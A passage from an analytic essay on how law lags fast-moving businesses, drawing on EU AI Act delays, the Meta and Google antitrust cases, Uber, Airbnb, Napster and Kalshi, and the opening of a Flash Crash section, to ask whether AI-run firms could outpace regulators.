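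The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same regulation banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans have applied since December 2, 2026. EU lawmakers can therefore finish a law in about eight months if they have a deadline and broadly agree.

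Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after the new dates. If a provider has sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This favours firms that rarely change their products, since they could keep the exemption for years. A provider whose AI redesigns its products every week would lose it almost at once.

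### Where the time goes

To speed up lawmaking, people need to know which part of the process was slow, not only that a law took seven years. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay into three parts. The paper is about robots that use general AI models, and mainly about their effects on workers, but the division also applies to other new kinds of business.

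*Observational lag* is the time before officials can reliably see what is happening. Suppose robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while the workers keep picking and packing. Employment statistics would show the same people in the same jobs, even though their work and perhaps their hours had changed. Liu proposes measuring this lag by how often companies report, how old the reports are when they arrive and what share of robots the reports cover. Coverage matters because a government might respond quickly to every robot it knows about while most robots go unreported.

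*Institutional lag* is the time between a verified sign of trouble and a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. By this standard, neither the proposal of the EU's AI Act in 2021 nor its entry into force in 2024 ended the lag for high-risk AI, because the act's duties for such systems do not become enforceable until December 2027.

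*Distributive lag* is the time between when workers or regions suffer measurable harm and when they receive support. The same measure could apply to people whom a business injures. Many steamboat victims never received compensation. The 1838 act treated any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people sued, partly because many owners were *judgment-proof*, or too poor to pay what a court might order.

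Steamboats also show that observation includes both noticing a harm and finding its cause. Officials knew about boiler explosions at once but did not know what caused them. A popular theory held that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The Franklin Institute disproved this by 1836, but its report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. During the intervening period of about 13 years, most of the people running boilers had probably never seen the Institute's findings.

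The most useful of Liu's proposals would shorten institutional lag by fixing the trigger for a review in advance. In one example, regulators would have to start a review if robots' operating hours in a warehouse business rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Officials would argue about the thresholds once, before any harm, rather than argue each time about whether to start a review. The numbers are illustrative, and Liu warns that companies may game whatever they have to report. Liu also does not measure any of the three lags for a real industry, so the paper cannot show which is usually the longest.

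### Reasons a late rule may do little harm

Many new businesses do not need new rules. If a start-up's AI agents mislead investors, a court can apply the existing law of fraud, just as it would if the founder had misled them. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's book describes this as the normal work of judges, who look for the principle behind an old rule and apply it to new facts. The suit over the Hugging Face break-in may be an example. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, the maximum under its general unfair-competition law, so it probably did not have to wait for a statute about AI agents.

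General laws can also let an agency act before a specific law exists. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) points out that the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology after 15 years of discussion. But in 2017 the EPA had used its general powers over chemicals to make companies report on the nanoscale materials they produced. Without such powers, governments often fall back on guidelines and voluntary standards, which are quicker to write but easier to ignore. The same article reports that about two-thirds of 634 such programmes for AI had no public mechanism to ensure compliance.

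A general law mostly moves delay from the legislature to the courts rather than removing it. The Sherman Act already covered Standard Oil in 1890, but the breakup came 21 years later. The federal lawsuit took four and a half of those years. For most of the remaining time, the government could have sued the company under the Act but did not.

Rules can also come too early. If Congress had banned high-pressure boilers in 1824, it would have outlawed the standard engine on the western rivers and might not have saved many lives. A congressional report found that low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries up to 1832, although this may only mean that more people travelled on boats that used them. The European Union's AI Act had some of the same problems. In 2026 the EU rewrote the act's definition of a "safety component", acknowledging that the original was so unclear that it risked treating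 harmless systems as high-risk. The EU also softened a duty to train staff about AI after deciding that it did not suit every kind of company. Both changes came within two years of the act's entry into force.

The case for waiting is weaker when legislators can correct a law this quickly. The worst early rules are those that legislators cannot easily undo, because companies have built factories around them or the groups that benefit defend them. An early rule that expires unless the legislature renews it would carry less of this risk.

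Some of the delay comes from political disagreement. In the steamboat debates, early supporters of regulation tended to be Whigs, while Democrats tended to defend the owners' property rights. The Securities Act passed 12 weeks after Franklin Roosevelt took office, and the main change since the winter was who held power. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies, too, finished rules faster when one party controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline.

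Laws can be slow because people disagree about them, not only because procedures are slow. This adds to the concern about AI-run organizations, because AI could draft a bill in minutes but the bill's supporters would still need the votes. Companies that profit from the gap in the law would also have a strong incentive to prolong the disagreement.

### Whether the law ever kept pace

Judging by these cases, the law has rarely kept pace with new kinds of business. After Congress began considering steamboat and railway laws, it took more than a decade to pass the first of each and much longer to pass effective ones. Legislatures have acted within months, but usually after a disaster, a court ruling or an election settled an argument that was already years old. Premise 1 is therefore as weak for rules as for lawsuits.

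Faster firms could still make a difference, because the harm from a late rule depends on how much business takes place before it arrives. Between 1825 and 1852, the death rate from steamboat explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers fell by about 80%, but travel grew about fortyfold, so yearly deaths rose from about 30 to about 240. A year of delay by Congress therefore led to more deaths at the end of this period than at the start.

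An AI-run business could do more damage than a steamboat line before the law catches up, even if legislatures are no slower than before, because it could grow faster. If western steamboat traffic had jumped from its 1825 level to its 1838 level in the first year, passengers and crews would have travelled about 2.6 times as many miles before the first safety act. At the same risk per mile, about 2.6 times as many people would have died, with Congress taking just as long to act. A company that can copy its AI workers could grow this quickly in businesses that need few boats, buildings or other physical assets that take time to build.

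The comparison may overstate the danger, because more traffic would have caused more explosions sooner, and the explosions made Congress act. But an AI-run lender that overcharged each customer by a few dollars a month could grow just as fast without causing harm that was as hard for legislators to ignore.

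## When the market changes before the lawsuit ends

Even when a law already covers a business, somebody has to bring a case under it and win, and the defendant keeps doing business in the meantime. The market may change so much that the plaintiff can no longer prove a violation. The plaintiff may prove one, but the remedy it wanted may no longer suit the market. Or so many people may come to depend on the conduct that a judge hesitates to stop it. If courts could control firms only by keeping pace with them, as premise 1 implies, falling behind should have done the most harm in fast-moving technology markets.

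### Proving a monopoly five years later

Facebook, now called Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, reviewed both purchases and let them go ahead. In December 2020 the FTC sued to break up Meta, arguing that it had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" (apps for keeping up with friends and family) by buying the companies that threatened it. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks.

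Much of *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, depended on the year in which Meta's monopoly power was assessed. Under the Sherman Act, a company breaks the law if it holds monopoly power and keeps it by means other than competing on the merits. But the FTC sued under a section of another statute, which lets the agency seek a court order against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Judge Boasberg took the present tense literally and required the FTC to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of judgment. He said that allowing orders against the lingering harm of past violations might be "a sensible statutory scheme", but held that Congress had not passed one.

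By then Meta had a new rival in TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018. Its algorithm picks a feed of short videos, mostly by strangers, for each user. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, friends' posts accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Boasberg remarked that his 2021 and 2022 opinions in the case had not even mentioned TikTok.

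Meta's market share depended on which apps counted as its competitors. The FTC proposed a market of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, in which Meta had 85% of the time people spent, according to Reason's *The Federal Trade Commission Won't Give Up Its Crusade Against Meta* (2026). Judge Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which reduced Meta's share to about 30%. The FTC's own expert put the share at 54% when TikTok was included but YouTube was not, and courts have generally looked for at least 65% as evidence of monopoly power.

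Only a very quick judgment might have gone the other way. Boasberg wrote that the friend-sharing apps "may have been a market unto themselves" when the FTC sued, a remark that Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026) quote in support of the FTC's appeal in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*. But by 2022, an estimate that Meta submitted put its share of a market including TikTok at 58%, already too low for the FTC's case. At today's median pace, a case filed in December 2020 would have reached trial in the autumn of 2023. The FTC would also have had to show that the purchases were anticompetitive, which Boasberg never needed to decide.

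The FTC lost more time before the suit than during it. It filed its complaint eight years after the Instagram purchase, and TikTok was not available in the United States for the first six of those years.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In its May brief, it argued that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). Boasberg had cited a 2023 ruling from his own court as reaching the same result. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026). They point out that states and private parties sue under a similar statute, and they list six federal appeals courts that judged market power in such cases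 on evidence from before or around the time of the complaint. The appeal was still being briefed in late August.

If the FTC wins, a slow trial will no longer defeat a claim over a violation that existed when the agency sued. This problem with delay therefore comes partly from how a judge read one sentence in a statute, and an appeals court or Congress could fix it without making trials faster.

Both briefs warn that Boasberg's rule rewards defendants for stalling. The states note that defendants hold most of the evidence, so they could quickly hand over new data when their market share has fallen and withhold it when their share has risen. Neither brief shows that Meta did this. The FTC also caused some of the delay, because Boasberg dismissed its first complaint in 2021 for asserting that Facebook had a monopoly without adequately supporting the claim.

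Salop and colleagues describe how a monopolist can also escape by moving into a neighbouring market and then arguing that the two are one large market with plenty of competitors. Meta took about two years after TikTok's American launch to enter its neighbouring market by adding Reels to Instagram. An AI-run organization whose AI systems write its software might need only weeks to make a similar move.

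The firm would still need the market to change too. Boasberg traced the change in social media to six developments, most of them outside Meta's control. For example, mobile data became faster and cheaper, and the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Users' habits may take years to change even if a company can redesign its app every night.

### Choosing a remedy for a different market

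After finding a violation, courts often hold a separate hearing to decide on a remedy based on current facts. A government can therefore prove a violation and still be too late to get the order it wanted. The table compares the Meta case with four other American suits against dominant technology companies.

| Case | Government sued | Ruling on the violation | Outcome in the trial court | Months from suit to outcome |
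|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 156 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000, violation | Settlement approved, November 2002 | 54 |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024, violation | Breakup refused, September 2025 | 59 |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, no violation | Case lost, November 2025 | 59 |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025, violation | Breakup refused, September 2026 | 44 |

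People ran all of these companies, and the courts did not keep pace with any of them, which is more evidence against premise 1.

The government accused IBM of monopolizing general-purpose computers. By the time it dropped the case as meritless, many customers had moved to smaller machines and IBM was selling a personal computer. A verdict in the early 1970s would at least have dealt with the industry the government had complained about. But the government might have lost even a quick trial, since it came to think its own case had no merit.

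Microsoft used its control of the Windows operating system against Netscape, which made a competing web browser. A trial judge ordered a breakup of Microsoft in June 2000, only 25 months after the government sued. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, and the government settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct. By then, Netscape had lost most of its users. To save Netscape, a court would probably have had to act within months, while Microsoft was still winning over those users.

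The appeals court in the Microsoft case remarked that six years had passed since the earliest disputed conduct, an eternity in the computer industry. As the Texas Office of the Attorney General recounts, the court said judges should still rule on whether the company broke the law, and should deal with changes in the market when they design the remedy. Even when a court can do little about the original harm, other firms learn from its ruling what they may not do.

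In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it the default search engine on their products. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. Mehta refused both requests, though he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the rise of generative AI was important in his decision not to force a sale of Chrome. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that he allowed the payments to continue because of both competition from AI and the harm a ban would do to the companies Google pays. Vaheesan's institute filed briefs for the government, and he considers the remedies far too weak.

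OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 25 months after the search suit began. A remedy before that date could hardly have relied on competition from chatbots, so a quicker judgment might have changed the result. The court would have had to be about as fast as the one that ordered Microsoft's breakup. Even then, Mehta's concern for Apple and the others would have remained.

The case is now on appeal. The government wants the appeals court to end the payments, while Google wants it to overturn the finding that Google broke the law. They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the suit began (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The two sides are also still arguing about what Mehta's order requires (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). States that joined the suit warn that Google remains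 "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Banning future payments would still leave Google with the profits it had already made.

The other Google case concerned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its software for managing ads if they wanted proper access to its ad exchange, where the advertisers were. In September 2026 the public learned that she had refused to make Google sell either product. She instead ordered it to open up its technology, a fix the Justice Department called "substantial", according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

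The speed of this case probably had little effect on the decision to keep Google's ad tech business intact. The case was the fastest of the five to reach an outcome, and the title of Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* suggests that the decision was not close. According to the article, the two federal agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. Those failures have different causes, so slow courts don't explain all of them.

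Delay in one case can also delay others. Publishers are suing Google in New York over its advertising tools, and Google wants to postpone that trial while it appeals Brinkema's ruling. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that the publishers are asking the judge to go ahead with the trial.

### When too much depends on the conduct

Sometimes the facts and the available remedies change little, but a ruling against the defendant would do more harm the longer the case lasts. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that this is happening in the copyright suits against AI developers. The main question in many of them is whether training a model on copyrighted text is "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without a licence.

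By one count that Wilf-Townsend cites, copyright holders have filed 105 such suits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the docket, the court's numbered list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries, with no trial in sight. In the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082, a request for records of what Microsoft's chatbot had written, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert witness. In the first three months of that year, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. It has kept growing, and the company's November securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

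Docket entries measure paperwork, so the comparison is weak evidence of how close the case is to a decision. The amount of money that now depends on the answer matters more for the argument. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about as much in AI in 2026 as the world's 25th largest economy produces in a year. Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge could write a plausible opinion for either side on most of the important legal questions about AI. With this much at stake, he expects judges to avoid the answer that would badly damage the industry. He hopes training will turn out to be fair use, so he isn't making this argument out of dislike for the likely result.

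There is little evidence that judges behave like this. Wilf-Townsend's best example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors won a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge William Alsup had held Anthropic liable for pirating books but not for training on them. That fits the theory, but Alsup would have ruled the same way if he just thought training was lawful. If the argument is right, a quicker judgment in the New York Times case would have been more likely to go against OpenAI, although nobody can say how likely.

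Mehta's ruling in the search case may be a better example. He let Google keep making payments like the estimated $20 billion Apple received in 2022, partly because of the harm that losing them would cause. Vaheesan replies that companies as rich as Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money.

The breakup of Standard Oil showed that size does not always protect a company, but it changed who owned the refineries without closing them. A ban on training with copyrighted text, by contrast, could force developers to rebuild their products. Judges should find it easier to order a large industry to pay than to order it to stop. Anthropic, for example, now takes in $1.5 billion about every eight days.

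Delay can also hold an industry back. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of health care, where companies may avoid AI tools until they know who is liable for mistakes. It is hard to tell in advance whom a slow court will help.

### Competition, caution and faster schedules

A market that changes during a lawsuit may be working well. *FTC v. Meta* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours free markets, describes social media as thriving and dynamic and urges the appeals court to uphold Meta's win. The findings of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia provide some evidence for this view. When Meta withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users, those who had it spent almost 50% more time on the app. If competition from TikTok pushed Meta to make something people wanted more, users may have gained much of what a breakup was supposed to give them. They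 would still have received nothing for the years before TikTok, because the order the FTC sought could only deal with the future.

Salop and colleagues doubt that the competition was as strong as it looked. In 1956 the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane, because buyers would switch to other wrappings if the price went up. But du Pont was already charging as much as buyers would bear, and at a monopoly price even poor substitutes look attractive. The economists argue that Boasberg made the same mistake by studying what Meta's users did after the company had filled its apps with advertising. The FTC raised this objection at trial without success. If the objection is correct, delay helps a monopolist by giving it more time to raise its price before anyone tests whether customers would leave.

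A lawsuit may also make a company more careful long before any judgment. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would start selling software separately from its computers. This helped create an independent software industry, though historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced IBM's decision. Google, by contrast, was still paying Apple in 2022, two years into a lawsuit over those payments.

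Judges have some control over how long a case takes. Wilf-Townsend urges them to give more weight to speed, and less to gathering every relevant fact, when an industry is changing as quickly as AI. The two Google cases show how much schedules can differ. Mehta's court took 46 months to rule that Google had broken the law, while Brinkema's took 27. Brinkema then took 17 months to decide on a remedy, compared with 13 for Mehta.

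Courts can also move too fast. The appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft partly because the trial judge had issued it without holding a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, and the government never got the breakup.

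## Companies that grow before the law is settled

Unlike Meta and Google, some companies count on legal delay from the start. They enter a business that current law may forbid and try to win so many customers that, by the time officials act, changing the law is easier than enforcing it.

Pollman and Barry named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). A regulatory entrepreneur enters a business knowing that the law is unclear or unfavourable, and plans from the start to change it. An earlier draft, Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), points out that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to the company as a repeal.

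Regulatory entrepreneurs build businesses whose plans depend on changing the law. Most corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal. American carmakers have long fought stricter fuel-economy rules, but their founders' plans did not depend on repealing a ban on making cars. Regulatory entrepreneurs also advertise and want to become legal, while ordinary lawbreakers usually hide and may even prefer to keep the law as it is. Bootleggers, for example, supported limits on liquor sales because the limits removed their legal competitors. Inventions that no rule covers are also different, since their owners have no law to change. The first steamboat owners, for instance, faced no safety law. The boundaries are not sharp, and Barry and Pollman accept that business plans depend on new law to varying degrees.

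### From launch to a new rule

The company first launches in a legal grey area. It needs an arguable reading of the law, which is often easy to find because the people who wrote the rules did not foresee the product. Uber could claim that taxi rules were never meant for a phone app. The company must also be able to bear the penalty. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines. But some American states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made payment start-ups more cautious.

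Speed matters most when a company has to grow. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that it would probably take longer to debate, pass and enforce new rules than it would take Airbnb to become a global business. This is close to the argument from speed, but Wong was advising start-ups run by people. Fast growth takes money and a product that can serve new customers without much extra work. Uber, for example, at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride.

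Suppose two companies each start with 1,000 customers, and a regulator takes 13 weeks to act. If one doubles its customers every month and the other doubles them every week, the first will have about 8,000 by then and the second about 8 million. An elected official could lose the next election over closing the second company.

Customers are only useful in this way if the company can get them to act. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him within a few days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Uber received a temporary permit several weeks later. Workers help too, especially if the public sympathizes with them. Uber's advertisements in New York featured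 drivers who had struggled to find jobs or pay their mortgages.

Finally, the company bargains over a new rule. It does best with officials who answer to voters, and in cities and states, where a campaign costs less than in Congress and the company can pick places where it expects to win. The rule it gets may be narrow. Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibit to protect dealers. New Jersey changed its law to let Tesla open up to four dealerships, but the change applied only to zero-emission carmakers that already had a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant only Tesla.

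### Uber in New York, and Napster

Uber started in New York in 2011 and added almost 12,000 cars in about four years. The city's fleet of licensed cabs had grown from about 12,000 to 13,000 in the previous 75 years. In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of companies like Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which always showed a 25-minute wait and sent users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan in July.

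New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars in August 2018, three years after Mayor Bill de Blasio first tried to limit their number. By then Uber and its rivals had added tens of thousands of cars, and the drivers already working kept their licences. Because of the delay, the cap froze a much larger fleet than the one de Blasio had wanted to limit.

Airbnb's history is more mixed, and shows that a company that has grown too big to ban can still lose most of a large market years later. San Francisco changed its housing laws in 2014 to allow short-term rentals. In November 2015, Airbnb spent $8.4 million to defeat a local ballot measure that would have tightened the limits, and won by ten points. But in September 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires hosts to register, and most of Airbnb's short-term listings there soon disappeared.

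Napster, a program for sharing music files, failed much sooner. It launched in June 1999, and record companies sued that December. The lawsuit brought publicity and more users, and Napster eventually had tens of millions. In July 2000 a federal judge ordered Napster to stop people from trading copyrighted songs, and an appeals court mostly agreed the following February. Napster shut down its network in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

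The courts took 19 months from the lawsuit to shut Napster down, which is not especially fast, and it grew enormously in that time. It still lost because copyright is national law, federal judges are not elected, and the record companies could sue without waiting for a regulator. This is some evidence against Wilf-Townsend's prediction that judges will avoid rulings that would badly damage the AI industry. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because Napster had many users but almost no revenue.

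Barry and Pollman find that many of the best-known failures involved fights over national law in federal court. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lobbied Congress and the federal communications regulator before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014. It was bankrupt by the end of the year. The makers of video recorders won in the Supreme Court in 1984, after a case that lasted more than seven years. Millions of households had bought a recorder by then, but nobody can say whether this influenced the justices.

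### Prediction markets and state gambling law

The same kind of contest is now under way over Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. It started in 2018 with contracts on economic events such as changes in inflation, according to Front Office Sports' *Trump Admin Looks Likely to OK Kalshi Sports Offerings*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, licenses the exchange. A licensed exchange can usually list a new contract one business day after certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *Betting on the Future* recounts that Kalshi used this procedure for sports contracts soon after it beat the CFTC in court over election contracts.

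Kalshi's sports contracts began trading in January 2025, and within two months Nevada ordered the company to stop offering them. Kalshi argues that the contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial contract that federal law covers, and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply. It kept offering them and grew quickly. In July 2026, the month of the World Cup final, its customers traded more than $37 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi and prediction markets experience explosive growth, but also new legal challenges*. The company was then raising money at a valuation of $40 billion, about four times its valuation eight months earlier.

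The federal appeals courts disagree. One sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. In August 2026 another ruled for Nevada, holding that trading the sports contracts is gambling (CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*), and in October a third let Tennessee and Ohio apply their gambling laws (ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws*, 2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have urged the Supreme Court to take the New Jersey case (Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). In late October Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). If Barry and Pollman are right about criminal penalties, the charges may worry Kalshi's founders more than another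 fine would.

Kalshi's most important ally is the CFTC, formerly its opponent. In June 2024 the agency proposed to restrict event contracts. After a change of president, it dropped its appeal over the election contracts in May 2025 and withdrew the restrictive proposal in February 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It proposed a new rule that June (CFTC, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026) and approved the final version on December 4, 175 days after the proposal was published (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Most of the Interior Department's rules between 1976 and 1990 took longer.

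The CFTC's new rules explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, as Yang reports in *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*. Three days after the CFTC acted, Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to delay its review. Kalshi argued in its brief, which Gouker quotes in *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (2026), that the dispute would decide "the viability of a large and growing industry", and the industry gets larger each month without a ruling.

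Growth does not explain all of Kalshi's success. The CFTC dropped its appeal when the sports contracts were about four months old, so the change of president probably mattered more than the number of customers. In Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi’s Prediction Contracts Spark Wide-Ranging Legal Battle*, David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, said that a company doing what Kalshi does has to be "very confident" that the CFTC will not act. That confidence could disappear after another election. Kalshi is also unusual in having a federal licence, which it uses as a defence against the states. Uber had nothing similar when it ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco.

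### What an AI-run organization could shorten

A hypothetical AI-run company writes letters for tenants who want their deposits back. Every American state restricts legal work by non-lawyers, and it is often unclear whether such a letter counts as legal work. Within a few days, the company's AI systems could read the rules of all 50 states, write a version of the service for each state and prepare an argument that each version is legal. A start-up run by people might need a year, and would probably begin with one or two states.

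When a company expands city by city, officials in the later cities can see what went wrong in the first. A company that launched everywhere at once would deprive regulators of that warning, but it would also lose the chance to choose friendly places and build on early wins, and it would give officials in every state a reason to object at the same time. Kalshi's contracts were available nationally almost from the start, which may be one reason so many states joined forces against it.

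The letters company could serve a million tenants as easily as a thousand, but it could not make them loyal in a week, because a tenant would not have much reason to defend it until they had sent the letter, waited for the landlord to answer and got the money back. The company would also have few workers to feature in its advertisements. Barry and Pollman say Google's self-driving cars have a similar problem because people associate them with lost jobs.

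AI could write the protest emails, but this would probably reduce their value. City hall took 20,000 emails seriously because thousands of New Yorkers had bothered to send them. Even before chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the federal government received about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Officials who suspect that a machine wrote the emails they receive may start to count only people who turn up in person.

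AI would do little to shorten bargaining, which depends on legislators' calendars, but an AI-run company might avoid bargaining altogether. If Ohio banned the letters, the company could start selling a form that same afternoon for tenants to fill in themselves, and it could change the product again if Ohio banned the form. Lawyers call this *regulatory arbitrage*, which means changing how a transaction is structured, but not its substance, to get better legal treatment. Barry and Pollman distinguish it from regulatory entrepreneurship. Arbitrage may be the easier of the two for a company that can redesign its product in hours, since it needs no loyal customers and no new law. A state could respond with a broader rule that covers the product's purpose, but that rule might also stop a tenants' association from giving away the same form.

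### Whether the public gets to choose

Defenders of regulatory entrepreneurship think it can make lawmaking more democratic. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) describes the practice as a source of "democratic feedback and dynamism". Barry and Pollman, who are cautiously optimistic, explain how this can happen. Limits on the number of taxis were worth a lot to each taxi owner and cost each passenger little, so the owners organized and the passengers did not. Uber gave passengers an easy way to complain. It also let them judge a service they had used, whereas a debate before Uber launched would have relied on predictions.

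Abbey Stemler's 2018 article *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy* treats campaigns by platforms such as Uber and Airbnb as a danger. Everyone in a city can vote for the officials who set its taxi rules, while Uber's petitions come from its customers. People who never use Airbnb may still have to live next door to an Airbnb rental. Customers may also be judging a temporary fare that investors subsidize, or false information, such as a 25-minute wait that the app displays regardless of traffic. Barry and Pollman add that popularity is weaker evidence of a good law when people tend to misjudge their own interests, as with gambling.

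The objection is stronger for some of these cases than for others. San Francisco's voters decided on the Airbnb measure themselves, although they saw more than 120 minutes of television advertising against it for every minute in favour. Ohio's voters rejected a 2015 plan to legalize marijuana that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, even though the campaign for it had spent over $20 million. In Virginia, by contrast, state officials backed down within days under pressure from Uber's customers and lobbyists, without a public vote.

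Faster growth would weaken the argument that the public can judge a working service, because some harms take time to appear. If the letters company's AI got a filing deadline wrong, its customers might not find out until they lost in court months later. By then the company could have a million satisfied users whose cases had not yet reached court, and a legislature might already have changed the law to suit them.

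## The 2010 Flash Crash and the response of market regulators

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 is the main precedent for premise 3, that legal institutions cannot respond to fast organizations in time. Trading firms that can act in thousandths of a second took part in a collapse of American share prices that lasted only minutes. Uber and Kalshi, by comparison, grew over months, which gave officials some time to react. The crash is a useful test of the premise because regulators already had broad powers over the markets involved.

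### Trading in milliseconds

A *high-frequency trader* is a firm whose computers buy and sell shares or similar contracts many times a day, hold them briefly and earn a little on each trade. Market makers have long done something similar at a slower pace. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so an investor who wants to sell does not have to wait for a buyer.

Fast trading programs react within milliseconds, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light. At these speeds, the distance between markets matters. Light takes just under four milliseconds to travel from Chicago, the centre of American futures trading, to New Jersey, where computers match many share trades. Trading firms have built straighter cables and chains of microwave towers to send data almost that fast.

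*The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, has unusually good data on these firms. It uses the CFTC's confidential records of every regular trade in the E-mini on May 6 and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so buying one is a bet that those companies' shares will rise.

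More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini on those days. The researchers identified the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did about 34% of all E-mini trading. Each traded about 30 times as often as an ordinary market maker.

### The afternoon of May 6

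Staff at the CFTC and the SEC reconstructed the crash in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary. Investors were already nervous that Greece might default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

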